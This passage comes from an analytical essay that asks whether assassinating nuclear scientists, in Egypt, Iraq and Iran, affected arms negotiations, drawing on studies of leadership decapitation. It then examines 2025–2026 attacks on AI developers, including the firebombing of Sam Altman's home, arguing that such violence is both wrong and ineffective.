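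Garner goes further, and thinks the dead had skills that take decades to learn on the job and that none of this knowledge survived in writing "as far as we know". But his figures do not fit together well. He reports that Israeli intelligence believed a group of possibly fewer than forty people had the integrated knowledge needed for a weapon, and later places that knowledge in "perhaps a dozen minds". If the true number was near forty, most of the group may have survived June 2025.

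Evidence suggests that Iran also tried to write this knowledge down. The Institute quotes minutes from 2003, when the leaders of the Amad Plan were shrinking it and hiding what remained. Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi, a physicist who died in the 2025 strikes, urged his colleagues to document everything they had done. Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, who died in 2010, wanted complete scientific records and a way to keep good staff. The people at those meetings were already planning for the loss of staff. Documents cannot fully replace experience, and Israel stole many of them in 2018, but other copies may exist.

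Iranian officials publicly disagreed about the damage. Eslami told Frontline that the deaths had "zero impact" on the nuclear programme, but he had insisted that the men did no weapons work and could hardly have said otherwise. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five scientists, admitted that the loss had "created a gap" that would take time to fill. His remark is better evidence because it was awkward for his government, though he too expected others to replace them.

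Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who worked on non-proliferation, expected the next generation of doctoral students to work out what their teachers had known. He thought that killing people and bombing facilities together would delay the programme longer than either alone, but that Iran would rebuild it. Pavel Podvig, an analyst in Geneva, thought nuclear material mattered most, because once a country has it, the rest is reasonably well known.

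Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the 2025 war began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA can no longer say how much remains or where it is. According to the Post, the CIA had judged that Iran could make a crude device from its existing uranium in about six months, though a missile could not carry it. Garner accepts that the loss of experts would affect such a device least. The killings have therefore probably delayed a missile warhead more than they delayed a simple bomb.

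Within days of the killings, Zarka, speaking for the government that carried them out, said that losing the whole group had set Iran back "by quite a number of years". American and IAEA officials also speak of a setback of years, but they mean the combined effect of all the attacks. No independent estimate separates the effect of the deaths from that of the destroyed plants.

It is also uncertain whether Iran now wants a bomb more than it did before. Larijani told Frontline that building one was not Iran's policy. Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, is dead, and the Revolutionary Guards have tightened their hold on the country. These changes could make Iran more likely to decide to build a weapon, but no public evidence shows that it has done so. If it did, Khamenei's death and two wars would be more obvious reasons than the loss of eleven scientists.

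### Whether the delay became an agreement

Schram argues that limited force helps when it makes the attacker willing to live with its rival's remaining strength. By most accounts, the first war delayed Iran's nuclear program, and Iran had said that it was no longer enriching uranium because of the damage to its plants. This did not satisfy Israel and the United States for long, and they went to war again less than nine months after the first attack.

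There is little reason to credit the June 2026 memorandum to the killing of scientists a year earlier, although the memorandum is the best evidence that the strikes helped negotiations. A supporter of the strikes could argue that a weakened Iran had finally agreed to negotiate about its whole programme. But Iran had been negotiating about its programme before both attacks. The memorandum followed the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a war that had raised costs for American consumers, and the death of Iran's supreme leader. It put off the nuclear questions for 60 days, and the two sides then failed to settle them.

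Most of the harm to diplomacy would have happened without the scientists' deaths. If Israel had bombed the same plants in June 2025 but spared the scientists, Iran would still have refused to go to Muscat, and the IAEA would still have withdrawn its staff. Inspectors would still have missed a visit to a new enrichment plant in Isfahan that was due on the day the bombing started. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location. Iran's parliament would probably have passed a similar law that did not mention scientists.

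The deaths are likely to matter more if the two sides reach a deal and inspectors return. Before the war, the IAEA had unanswered questions about undeclared nuclear material and past activities at several sites. Abbasi and Tehranchi both attended the 2003 meetings where the Amad Plan's leaders discussed which work to hide and which to continue openly. Iran might never have let them speak freely to inspectors, but with both men dead, the IAEA would have to rely on documents and anyone else who remembers.

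## The weapons cases compared, and what statistical studies add

Israel killed scientists working for Egypt in the 1960s and for Iran in 2025, and it is the main suspect in the killings in between. The table covers the five cases in which such killings could have affected talks. It leaves out the killing of Gerald Bull because no government was negotiating with Iraq over his gun. The last column covers roughly three years after the killings, except for the 2025 case, where only eighteen months have passed.

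| Case | Talks beforehand | Could the programme replace the experts? | Attacker | Inspections | Outcome of talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 1962–63 | None on arms limits | Not from within Egypt | Israel, in secret until the Swiss arrests | None in place on missiles | No agreement; Nasser considered a nuclear pledge |
| Iraq, 1980 | Iraq and France bargaining over fuel | Apparently yes | Israel suspected | No known loss from the killings | Stricter French terms after the 1981 air strike; reactor never rebuilt |
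| Iran, 2010–12 | Stalled, with occasional meetings | Yes for enrichment, unclear for weapons design | Israel suspected, never admitted | Continued, but Iran turned on the IAEA | Interim accord in 2013, then the JCPOA |
| Iran, 2020 | None under way; Biden had promised to return to the JCPOA | Yes for enrichment, unclear for weapons design | Israel suspected, never admitted | Cut in 2021 under a law that the killing sped up | Came close to reviving the JCPOA, then failed |
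| Iran, 2025 | Sixth round two days away | Disputed | Israel, openly | Stopped by the bombing; a law then made scientists' safety a condition of their return | Memorandum to end the war, but no nuclear agreement |

Israel was not part of the talks in any of the five cases, although the American plan of 1963 would have bound it as well as Egypt. There is no sign in any of these cases that a killing made Israel accept terms it had earlier refused, although Schram's argument for limited attacks requires such a change. Schram may still be right about attacks that do more damage.

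The harm to inspections grew more serious with each of the three Iranian cases. But all three involve one government, which had a long quarrel with the IAEA. Iraq did not shut inspectors out after el-Meshad's murder.

Other effects each appeared in only one case. Egypt is the only case where experts left in large numbers, and they were foreign contractors with job offers at home. Israel openly killed scientists only in 2025, while it was bombing Iran, so the effect of the open killings cannot be separated from the effect of the war.

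How easily a programme could replace its experts does not predict how the talks went. Egypt's experts were the hardest to replace, but no agreement followed the attacks on them. Iran reached a deal even though its enrichment kept growing after the killings of 2010 to 2012. The bargaining model predicts the opposite, because in that model a deal becomes possible only after an attack does real damage. Five cases are too few to refute the model, especially as Egypt was not discussing limits when the attacks began.

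### Why Iran made a deal in 2015 but not in 2022

In the two most informative cases, Iran was the target, Israel was the suspect, nobody claimed responsibility for the killings, and the United States later negotiated with Iran. The talks succeeded in the case with four deaths but failed in the case with one.

Anger is an unlikely explanation, because Iran's government was ready to negotiate after about the same interval in both cases. It met the six powers in Istanbul three months after Ahmadi Roshan's death and joined the Vienna talks just over four months after Fakhrizadeh's.

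The two negotiations later took different courses. No confirmed killing of a nuclear scientist interrupted the talks that led to the 2013 accord, while the explosion at Natanz came within a week of the first meeting in Vienna. Iranian voters replaced an obstructive president with Rouhani in 2013, then replaced Rouhani with Raisi in the middle of the next negotiation. By 2021 the United States had also abandoned one agreement, and Biden could not promise that his successor would keep another. With only two cases and so many differences between them, nobody can isolate the effect of any one difference. But the disputes that held up the final text in 2022, over Russian trade and the listing of the Revolutionary Guards, had nothing to do with Fakhrizadeh.

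The December 2020 law is the outcome that a killing most plausibly helped bring about. The earlier murders led mainly to protests, which committed Iran to nothing. When Fakhrizadeh was killed, parliament already had a bill setting deadlines for enrichment and inspections, and his death helped the bill's supporters pass it quickly. A killing may therefore do more harm to a deal when its opponents already have a measure waiting.

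Scientists died in all five cases, so a researcher who looks only at such cases cannot know how the talks would have gone otherwise. In *Does Decapitation Work?*, Johnston similarly criticizes much of the research on militant leaders for examining only groups whose leaders had been captured or killed.

### Jordan and Whitlark's count of attacks on scientists

Jordan and Whitlark have the largest collection of cases, with nearly 100 from 1944 to 2025. The cases involve scientists in nine national nuclear programmes, and the United States and Israel allegedly carried out the most attacks.

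An earlier figure of theirs, 48, was much lower and covered only killings. Whitlark discussed it in *Targeting the Talent* (2022), a talk at the Notre Dame International Security Center (NDISC). According to NDISC, she remarked that 48 would be few if the strategy worked and a lot if it did not. The larger count also includes scientists whom states captured, threatened or injured. Adding the 14 or more deaths of June 2025 to the 48 gives about 62. If each death counts as one instance, roughly a third of the instances in the larger count are probably not killings.

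Many of the captures have no bearing on negotiations. The collection begins with Allied and Soviet forces racing to seize German scientists at the end of the Second World War, when nobody was negotiating with Germany over a bomb.

Even the number of deaths is uncertain. Jordan and Whitlark, in their article for Georgia Tech, count ten scientists in Iran's programme killed between 2007 and the June 2025 attack. That is about twice the number of confirmed murders, so their count presumably includes some suspicious deaths. Horschig, in *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*, mentions two scientists at a military research centre, Ayoob Entezari and Kamran Aghamolaei, who fell ill and died in May 2022 in circumstances that suggested Israeli involvement.

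Jordan and Whitlark doubt that targeting scientists works. They accept that losing an expert may delay a programme but think it unlikely to destroy one, partly because thousands more scientists may be working in Iran. Their full results are not out yet. Jordan's February 2026 CV still lists their paper on the subject as work in progress, and they wrote in 2025 that they were working on a book.

They study whether attacks stop a state from getting nuclear weapons, not whether attacks help or harm talks. Someone could use their cases to study talks by adding the state of diplomacy before and after each attack, but the sample would be much smaller than it looks. The four killings in Iran between 2010 and 2012 all bear on one negotiation, so they are not four independent tests. The cases cover nine programmes, some of which were never the subject of talks, so there might be only a handful of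 separate negotiations to compare.

A second dataset, by the political scientist Doreen Horschig, covers attacks meant to prevent nuclear proliferation between 1942 and 2023. Horschig found that assassination was the most common method, ahead of air strikes and sabotage. Other countries mostly responded only with verbal condemnation, and their response depended on whether the targeted country itself protested. This may help explain why Iran kept asking the IAEA and its member states to condemn the killings. But whether outsiders condemn an attack is a separate question from whether the negotiating parties make progress.

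### Why failed attempts are useful

Researchers who study the killing of political and militant leaders can partly correct for the selection effect, because attackers choose when to strike but do not fully control whether they succeed. On 29 November 2010, bombs in Tehran killed Majid Shahriari and wounded Fereydoon Abbasi. Whoever planned the attacks chose both men at the same point in the diplomacy, and luck probably had much to do with which of them survived. With enough attempts, researchers can use the failed ones to estimate what would have happened if the successful ones had also failed.

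The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken applied this idea to national leaders. They collected data on 298 assassination attempts since 1875, 59 of which killed the leader. A country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy if an attempt killed its autocrat than if he survived. This result depends on an autocrat's power over policy, so it is a poor guide to what happens after a physicist dies. Their method of comparing successful and failed attempts is better suited to studying attacks on scientists.

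Johnston used a similar approach for insurgent leaders. He found 118 attempts to kill or capture them in 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003, and 46 of the attempts succeeded, according to the Belfer Center's *The Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Combating Insurgencies*. To check whether success was largely luck, he compared conditions in the year before successful and failed attempts. Wealth, democracy, army size, terrain and distance from the capital were similar. Only the country's population differed noticeably, and that difference could have been due to chance.

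A campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when the government removed the leader than in a year when it tried and failed, though the margin of error is wide, from about 12 to 43 points. The government was also 32 points more likely to win. Johnston did not study settlements separately, but if every victory also counts as an ending, then other endings, the group that includes settlements, became about 5 points less common. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the safest reading is that removing leaders helped governments win and did not noticeably help them reach agreements.

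### The effect of trying

Comparing successful attacks with failed ones can hide the effect that matters most for diplomacy, which is the effect of the attempt itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that talks have a 40% chance of success if nobody attacks a scientist, 30% after a failed attempt and 28% after a successful one. A successful attack then lowers the chance by 12 percentage points, 10 of which come from the attempt itself. A researcher who compared only successful and failed attempts would find a difference of 2 points and might conclude that attacks barely matter.

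This is a real possibility for scientists, because much of the harm that Tobey and others describe comes from anger, mistrust and secrecy. Abbasi survived but still accused the IAEA of preparing the ground for murder.

Johnston recognised the problem and tried to separate the two effects. He used 932 years of campaigning, including years without any attempt, and matched years that looked alike in other ways. Successful attempts still raised the chance that a campaign would end by about 28 percentage points. Failed attempts lowered it by 1 to 3 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. He calls these results more speculative because matching can only account for differences he could measure.

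His finding is some evidence against a strong backlash, but it may not apply to weapons disputes. An insurgent group is already at war with the government, so one more raid may not make it much angrier. A bomb in the capital of a country formally at peace is a greater shock, and that country's government can respond in ways insurgents cannot, such as expelling inspectors.

### Do militant groups survive the loss of a leader?

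The research on terrorist groups is more divided. Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* studied 207 groups active between 1970 and 2008 and found that those that lost their leaders were more likely to die out. Jordan had earlier found that groups rarely collapse after losing a leader and called targeting leaders misguided. But when she reviewed the studies by Price and Johnston, she described them as rigorous and insightful.

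Scholars disagree partly over what counts as success. Johnston objects that earlier scholars usually counted a killing as a failure unless the group collapsed quickly. A group might survive but fight less well. Similarly, a weapons programme can lose years without ending. But a delay helps negotiations only if diplomats use it, and none of these studies measures whether they do.

Of the effects described in this research, the loss of skill is the most likely to apply to scientists. Johnston gives the example of Rohana Wijeweera, who led two uprisings in Sri Lanka. After the government captured him, his commanders could not carry out the operations he had planned, and both uprisings soon failed. A small weapons team might depend on one person in the same way, though a programme with thousands of staff is less likely to.

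### Killing leaders and negotiated endings

Studies of civil war come closest to addressing negotiated settlements. *Killing Kony* (Tiernay 2013) found that wars were 398% more likely to end, or about five times as likely, when a rebel leader died or was captured. That figure covers every kind of ending, including the rebels' defeat.

Ryckman (2020), in *Lasting peace or temporary calm?*, asked how the wars ended. According to Peace Science Digest's *Is Leadership Decapitation Effective at Sustainably Ending Civil War?*, she found 54 cases between 1989 and 2014 in which a government killed or captured a rebel leader. Thirty of those wars ended in the same year or the next. Losing a leader mostly made the fighting more likely to die down without a formal defeat, and had no meaningful relationship with negotiated settlement.

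Ryckman found that removing leaders had no effect on victory, while Johnston found that it did. They studied different periods and may have used different classifications for wars that faded away. Both found that removing leaders makes wars more likely to end, but neither offers evidence that it produces agreements. Ryckman's result is weaker evidence that removing leaders prevents agreements, because 54 cases may be too few to detect a modest effect.

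A leader's death could plausibly help or hinder negotiations. In a study of civil wars from 1980 to 2010, Prorok found that leaders responsible for starting a war were less likely to end it or make concessions, since they risked punishment if it went badly. Removing such a leader could therefore help. But the successor may not be able to speak for the whole movement. *Conflict Negotiations and Rebel Leader Selection* found that new rebel leaders reached talks faster if their own group had selected them, for example by election, because the government could see that the group was likely to hold together.

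Neither effect should normally follow the death of a scientist, because the same politicians remain in charge. Iran has exceptions in Salehi, who became foreign minister, and Abbasi, who ran the atomic agency. The research on leaders applies better to the deaths of Khamenei and Larijani in 2026, but still poorly. States have rarely used targeted killing against another state, as UK Times' *Israel is rapidly killing Iran's top leaders* (2026) points out, and Iran has several overlapping institutions that can outlast their leaders.

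Capturing someone can also have different effects from killing them. *Leadership decapitation in civil war* (Erdoğdu, 2025) examines Turkey's 1999 capture of Abdullah Öcalan, leader of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK). The PKK declared a ceasefire, and scholars, including Johnston, have cited the case as a success. Erdoğdu agrees that the capture created a chance to settle the conflict, because a jailed leader had reason to offer concessions and could still influence his followers. But he argues that it made a settlement harder in the longer run by increasing the number of people who could block one.

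A captured scientist has no followers to bring into negotiations. But he can reveal what a programme has achieved, as Heinz Krug did in Israel, and this might reduce the uncertainty that Fearon thought could prevent a bargain. It would help only if the captor learned that the programme was less dangerous than it had feared and softened its terms. Krug's captors shot him and continued their campaign.

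### Attacks on nuclear facilities

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines when states attacked nuclear facilities between 1941 and 2000, and includes cases in which a state seriously considered a strike but held back. Attacks on nuclear facilities are closer to the killing of nuclear scientists than attacks on rebels are, but the paper does not examine how they affect later diplomacy.

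States were more likely to attack, or to consider it, when they had fought the target before. The estimated effect of past violent conflict was 2.845 on the statistical model's scale, with a standard error of 1.006. The estimate does not translate directly into a percentage, but it is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In 2020, other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same figures. This confirms the calculation, but not the choice of model or cases. States were also more likely to attack highly authoritarian governments. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that every non-nuclear state that suffered a strike was undemocratic.

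These results are evidence for the selection effect, because states that have fought each other are likely to find agreement harder even if nobody attacks a nuclear plant. The effect probably applies to attacks on scientists too, since Israel had fought Egypt and Iraq before it targeted their programmes. Iran fits less well, because Israel and Iran had not fought a direct war by 2010, although Iran supported groups that fought Israel.

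Strikes that states considered but never carried out could serve as a comparison group, much like failed assassinations, but a less reliable one, because leaders' reasons for holding back may also affect the talks. In 1994 the United States seriously considered bombing North Korea's nuclear facilities. It held back partly because it expected the military toll to be too high, and the crisis ended in the Agreed Framework, a deal that limited the programme for a time. The United States also considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and India planned to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s. Neither strike took place, and both China and Pakistan later built nuclear weapons.

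## Attacks and threats by individuals against AI developers

The people accused of attacking or threatening AI developers in 2025 and 2026 appear to have acted on their own behalf rather than a state's. None of them represented a party to any talks about AI or could have promised that attacks would stop if a company or government gave in. Such attacks can still affect the chances of an agreement, mainly by changing how companies, officials and the public treat peaceful campaigners who share some of the attackers' fears.

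Such violence predates today's AI industry. Opponents of technology have long targeted academics and researchers as well as executives, according to GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology.

### From a lockdown to a firebombing

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to stay inside. Callers had told police that a 27-year-old man was threatening to go to several of the company's offices to "murder people", according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. The man had co-founded Stop AI, a group that protests at AI companies. He had allegedly assaulted one of its leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

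Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away and threatened to burn it down, according to Associated Press (2026). Police arrested him there. Neither incident injured anyone. Federal prosecutors allege that the man, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, had travelled from Texas to kill Altman and was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors.

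Two days later, two people allegedly shot at Altman's house from a car. Police caught them, but it was unclear whether they had meant to target him (Fortune, 2026). On 15 April a man slipped into the lobby of Anthropic, another AI developer, and told a guard that one of its executives was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reported, from records of the incident, that it ended without violence or an arrest. The article also reported that San Francisco police had responded to several threats against employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

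Someone also fired 13 bullets through the front door of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, according to Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026). Opposition to a single data centre is a different grievance from fear of human extinction, so it would be a mistake to count all these events as one campaign. In mid-April, Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reported no clear trend of AI-related violence. By July, Ellis and colleagues described a surge of violent rhetoric and threats, but only one "serious attempt at harm".

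### The prosecution

Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10 (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026). He also faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder (*Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, Courthouse News Service). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, and a judge has kept him in jail.

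His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis and that prosecutors have oversimplified the case. On 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which offers some defendants treatment instead of a trial. The defence was not seeking diversion at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

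The US attorney in San Francisco said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. The defence describes him as an ill young man who needs care. Both descriptions could be accurate, but the more his illness explains the attack, the weaker the attack is as evidence about other people with similar views about AI.

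### What changed afterwards

Stop AI and Pause AI both condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. Pause AI, a separate group that wants to halt the most advanced AI development, says none of the 34 messages he posted on its public chat server over two years contained an explicit call to violence. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting when the group told him it would.

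Holly Elmore, who runs Pause AI US, was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. She told Goldman that she then had to divide her attention between that work and questions about a man she did not know. This disrupted her work slightly, but Goldman does not mention any member of Congress cancelling a meeting.

Companies responded mostly by improving their security. Major AI firms began hiring national security and counter-terrorism experts, according to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*, and executives reconsidered their personal protection and how they talked about their products. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, September 2026) reported that the company was building a way to monitor its opponents.

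Wired's *US Law Enforcement Warns of 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Hatred Grows* described more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and regional intelligence centres, which showed a national effort to monitor "anti-tech extremism". That effort followed a presidential memorandum about a much broader range of political views than opposition to AI, so it might have happened without the attack on Altman.

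There is no good evidence that the attack changed any bill, negotiation or company safety policy. Peaceful opposition has had more visible results. Between April and June 2025, local resistance blocked or delayed 20 proposed data centres worth a combined $98 billion, according to The Next Web (2026).

### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of banning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), believes that nobody knows how to control such a system and that building one would kill everyone. People who disagree sometimes say that anyone who really believed this would resort to violence. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), written after the firebombing, argues that the belief instead leads to rejecting violence.

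He argues that a ban has to work everywhere, because if superintelligence can kill people on the other side of the planet, a data centre in Iceland is as dangerous as one in California. Stopping one person or company therefore does not help. If the head of an AI laboratory tried to shut it down, the owners would appoint someone else. If one company collapsed, its competitors would buy its chips. If the researcher about to make the next discovery died by accident, someone else would make it a few months later.

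He contrasts this with campaigns in which partial success counts. Blocking one coal plant, for example, leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. But shutting down 5% of AI research, he argues, would only slightly delay everyone's death from superintelligence, rather than save 5% of people.

Yudkowsky concludes that only enforceable international law could work. His organisation's draft treaty would move the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He accepts that law rests on force, which could include a conventional air strike on a data centre operating in breach of the ban if diplomacy failed. But he thinks lawful force differs from an attack on someone's home because people can avoid it by learning and following the rules.

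A treaty can also give the assurance that Pauly thinks coercion needs, because a country that complies with it has nothing to fear from it. A lone attacker cannot give that assurance. Even if an AI company had wanted to give in after the firebombing, nobody could have assured its staff that someone else would not attack them.

The argument's most disputable claim is that a short delay is worthless. Treaties take time to negotiate, and Schram argues that slowing a rival can make a deal possible. But the delay would have to be substantial, and losing one person would barely slow a field in which many companies pursue similar work. Wellerstein warns that a few people may hold a programme's unwritten knowledge, but this matters less when competitors are solving the same problems.

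The argument also counts against some lawful campaigning, since a local ban on data centres would not stop superintelligence either. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says he made the point to the sponsors of a proposed national ban on new data centres and that they later added a restriction on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. He thinks it plausible that his words had some effect.

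### Predictions about cooperation

Other opponents of violence within the AI safety movement predict that it would make an agreement less likely. They expect that China would stop engaging, AI policy would be made in private, and frightened company leaders would speed up development. The events of 2026 provide more evidence about some of these predictions than others.

The prediction about China is based on its government's intolerance of violence by private groups. Any serious limit on AI would need both China and the United States, and Beijing would supposedly cut off contact with a movement it associated with attacks. The 2026 attacks do not test this prediction, because they were local crimes that interrupted no known talks with China. Even if Beijing did refuse to meet campaigners, that would be a much smaller step than refusing to negotiate with Washington. Governments have kept negotiating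 after worse provocations, as Iran did in Geneva in 2010.

The prediction that AI would become a matter for security agencies has partial support. The reports that Wired obtained show officials treating opposition to technology as a possible threat, and in October McCabe (2026) examined the danger in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, written for CSIS, a Washington think tank. But watching protesters is different from deciding AI policy in secret. Confirming the prediction would require evidence that officials had cancelled public hearings or classified safety research because of the violence.

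Nothing so far shows that fear has made any company speed up, as it might if leaders under threat looked for safety in a quick technological lead. Altman responded publicly by calling for a good-faith debate. Competition already gives companies strong reasons to hurry, so only private records could reveal an extra effect of fear, for example by showing that a company brought forward a release because of threats.

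The predicted stigma appeared within days, when some Silicon Valley figures accused critics of AI of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows Pause AI and Stop AI, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want to regulate or pause AI with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks ignoring peaceful groups' concerns feeds the resentment that leads to violence.

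Kydd and Walter's reasoning implies that an attack does more damage when outsiders think the peaceful groups could have prevented it. Pause AI and Stop AI had almost no control over Moreno-Gama, so his alleged attack is poor evidence about their intentions. Weiss-Blatt in effect argues that their statements about extinction gave them more influence than they admit. If the groups vet volunteers and control their message, as Elmore says Pause AI does, they should reduce the risk of violence, but outsiders may then hold them responsible for anyone the vetting misses.

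### Must a violent fringe taint a movement?

Some people in these debates doubt that an attack would do lasting harm to peaceful campaigners. They point out that a few environmental groups have used sabotage without visibly discrediting the mainstream climate movement. The events of 2026 give this view some support, because there is no sign that Pause AI or Stop AI has collapsed. But formal separation does not prevent suspicion, and a few dozen messages on a public server were enough to put Pause AI in the headlines.

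Experiments on protest offer a rough test. Orazani and colleagues (2021) combined the results of laboratory studies in which people read news articles about real or hypothetical protests and then rated the protesters' cause. Nonviolent protest improved those ratings by a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25), where the standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If scores are normally distributed, about 60% of those who read about a nonviolent protest rated the cause above the comparison group's average, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect.

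For violent protest, the effect was d = −0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.12, so the experiments did not detect an effect in either direction. The interval includes harm up to about three-quarters as large as the benefit of nonviolence, and gains up to about half as large as that benefit. Violence may therefore still be harmful, and a large gain in sympathy is unlikely.

The comparison between violent and nonviolent protest is more informative. Nonviolent protest did better by 0.29, about three times the standard error if the two estimates are independent, so the difference is probably not due to chance. A movement that turned to violence might keep its existing support but miss the additional support that peaceful protest would have won.

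None of these experiments measured whether governments became more willing to sign a treaty or companies more willing to accept limits. Learning that someone tried to kill a named person at home might also provoke a much harsher reaction than reading about a violent protest. One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* who had reviewed the research was 90% confident that peaceful protest works and 80% confident that violent protest does not, but only 40% confident that it backfires. Those figures fit the evidence better than the claim that violence always harms its cause.

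Another commenter objected that the research may be biased, because academics might be reluctant to publish evidence that violence works, and movements that won by violence might have persuaded people to forget it. Both are possible, and both would make violence look less effective than it is. But the commenter's main examples of successful violence, the American and Russian revolutions, involved large organised forces fighting for control of a state. They are weak evidence about what one man with a firebomb can achieve in a country with elections and a working police force.

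### Violence as a signal

Some people say violence at least shows how serious the danger is, because nobody would risk decades in prison for a belief they did not hold. According to the criminal complaint, Moreno-Gama wrote that he had to set an example to show that he meant what he said.

An attack gives no one a reason to think that the attacker is right about AI. It may well prove that he is sincere, but his sincerity was never the main thing in doubt. People can also easily misread an attack. Moreno-Gama's lawyer attributes his conduct to psychosis, and a public that accepts this will learn nothing about the risks of AI from what he did. Campaigners have other ways to show commitment. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, which risked only his own health.

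Yudkowsky adds that some supporters of faster AI development have publicly taunted their opponents for not being violent. He infers that these supporters expect to benefit from an attack. Taunts are weak evidence of a considered view, since people often mock their opponents without thinking through the consequences, but it would be odd to goad opponents into something one feared.

### The moral case

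Attacking AI developers would be wrong even if an attack achieved its aim. Throwing a firebomb at a house before dawn puts everyone inside in danger of burning to death. Altman has a right not to be killed for his work, as do the guards, neighbours and relatives who might die with him. Private attackers also judge and punish people without giving them a chance to answer. The American officials who considered killing Heisenberg misjudged his work despite having intelligence services to advise them, and a person acting alone on what he has read about AI is even less fit to decide who should die.

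Some readers were uneasy that Yudkowsky's essay spends so long on why violence would fail, and wondered whether he would approve of violence if it could succeed. He has said that he would not, and pointed to an earlier essay in which he argues that, among humans, good ends do not justify such means. Others who share his fears about AI said more bluntly that trying to murder Altman was evil.

One commenter invoked a right of self-defence, arguing that people with no other recourse cannot be expected to refrain from attacking people who seem to be trying to kill everyone. Self-defence ordinarily covers force against someone who is about to kill, when nothing less would stop them. Altman was at home, his death would not have stopped the development of AI, and opponents of AI could still take their case to Congress, as Elmore was on her way to do.

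## AI researchers as possible targets in rivalry between states

Nobody has shown that a state killed an AI researcher to slow a rival's work. Iranian state media say that Israel has killed three AI specialists, but the evidence is weak. Any judgement about how such a killing would affect talks on AI therefore rests on analogy with the weapons cases.

Two AI researchers died on 13 June 2025 when Israel bombed a residential building in north-eastern Tehran, according to *Mystery surrounds death of Iranian AI pioneer in France* (Ramazani, 2026), written for the state channel Press TV. The Institute for Science and International Security describes everyone on the Israeli military's list of dead scientists as a nuclear scientist, and an AI specialist could easily have died that night because the intended target lived next door.

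### A death in Nice

The third man, Ali Ehsanian, died in Nice, France, in the spring of 2026, while Iran was at war with the United States and Israel. Ramazani writes that all the evidence points to the Mossad, but he offers nothing that connects Israel with the death. He argues from the timing of the death, Ehsanian's work with Iran's defence ministry during his military service, and the possible military uses of his research.

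Even the date of death is uncertain. Ramazani gives it as 28 March, while Iran's foreign ministry spokesman put it in mid-April. Ramazani also says the body arrived home on 11 June, nearly six weeks after the death, an interval that fits neither date.

French officials have said very little. Ramazani concedes that the police have not named Ehsanian publicly or confirmed a murder inquiry, and that prosecutors have not identified a suspect. *Iranian AI pioneer killed, Tehran blames Mossad* (Bar, 2026) reports that French police called the case unsolved and did not rule out murder, but gives no source for this. It also says that the police issued no public statement naming him. *Mystery surrounds the death in France of Iran's 'AI pionener'* (Ben Ari, 2026) notes that Press TV gave no details of how he died.

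Calling him an AI pioneer is an exaggeration. He finished his doctorate in 2024, on allocating capacity in future mobile networks. EURECOM, an engineering school near Nice, lists him as a doctoral student with four conference papers. A state that wanted to slow Iran's work on AI would have had little reason to target him, although the Heisenberg plot shows how badly outsiders can misjudge a scientist's role. The Iranian spokesman mentioned the case alongside two other murders of Iranians in France, and spoke of racism as well as terrorism.

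Ramazani argues that French silence is no evidence against a crime, since the French may be withholding information. By that reasoning, French silence could never count as evidence that Israel was innocent. General Groves reasoned in much the same way about the German bomb. Anyone who looks for a pattern will also find deaths that fit it. If a country has 50,000 people working on AI and one in a thousand dies each year, there will be 50 deaths a year, and a few of them will probably be sudden, unexplained or abroad.

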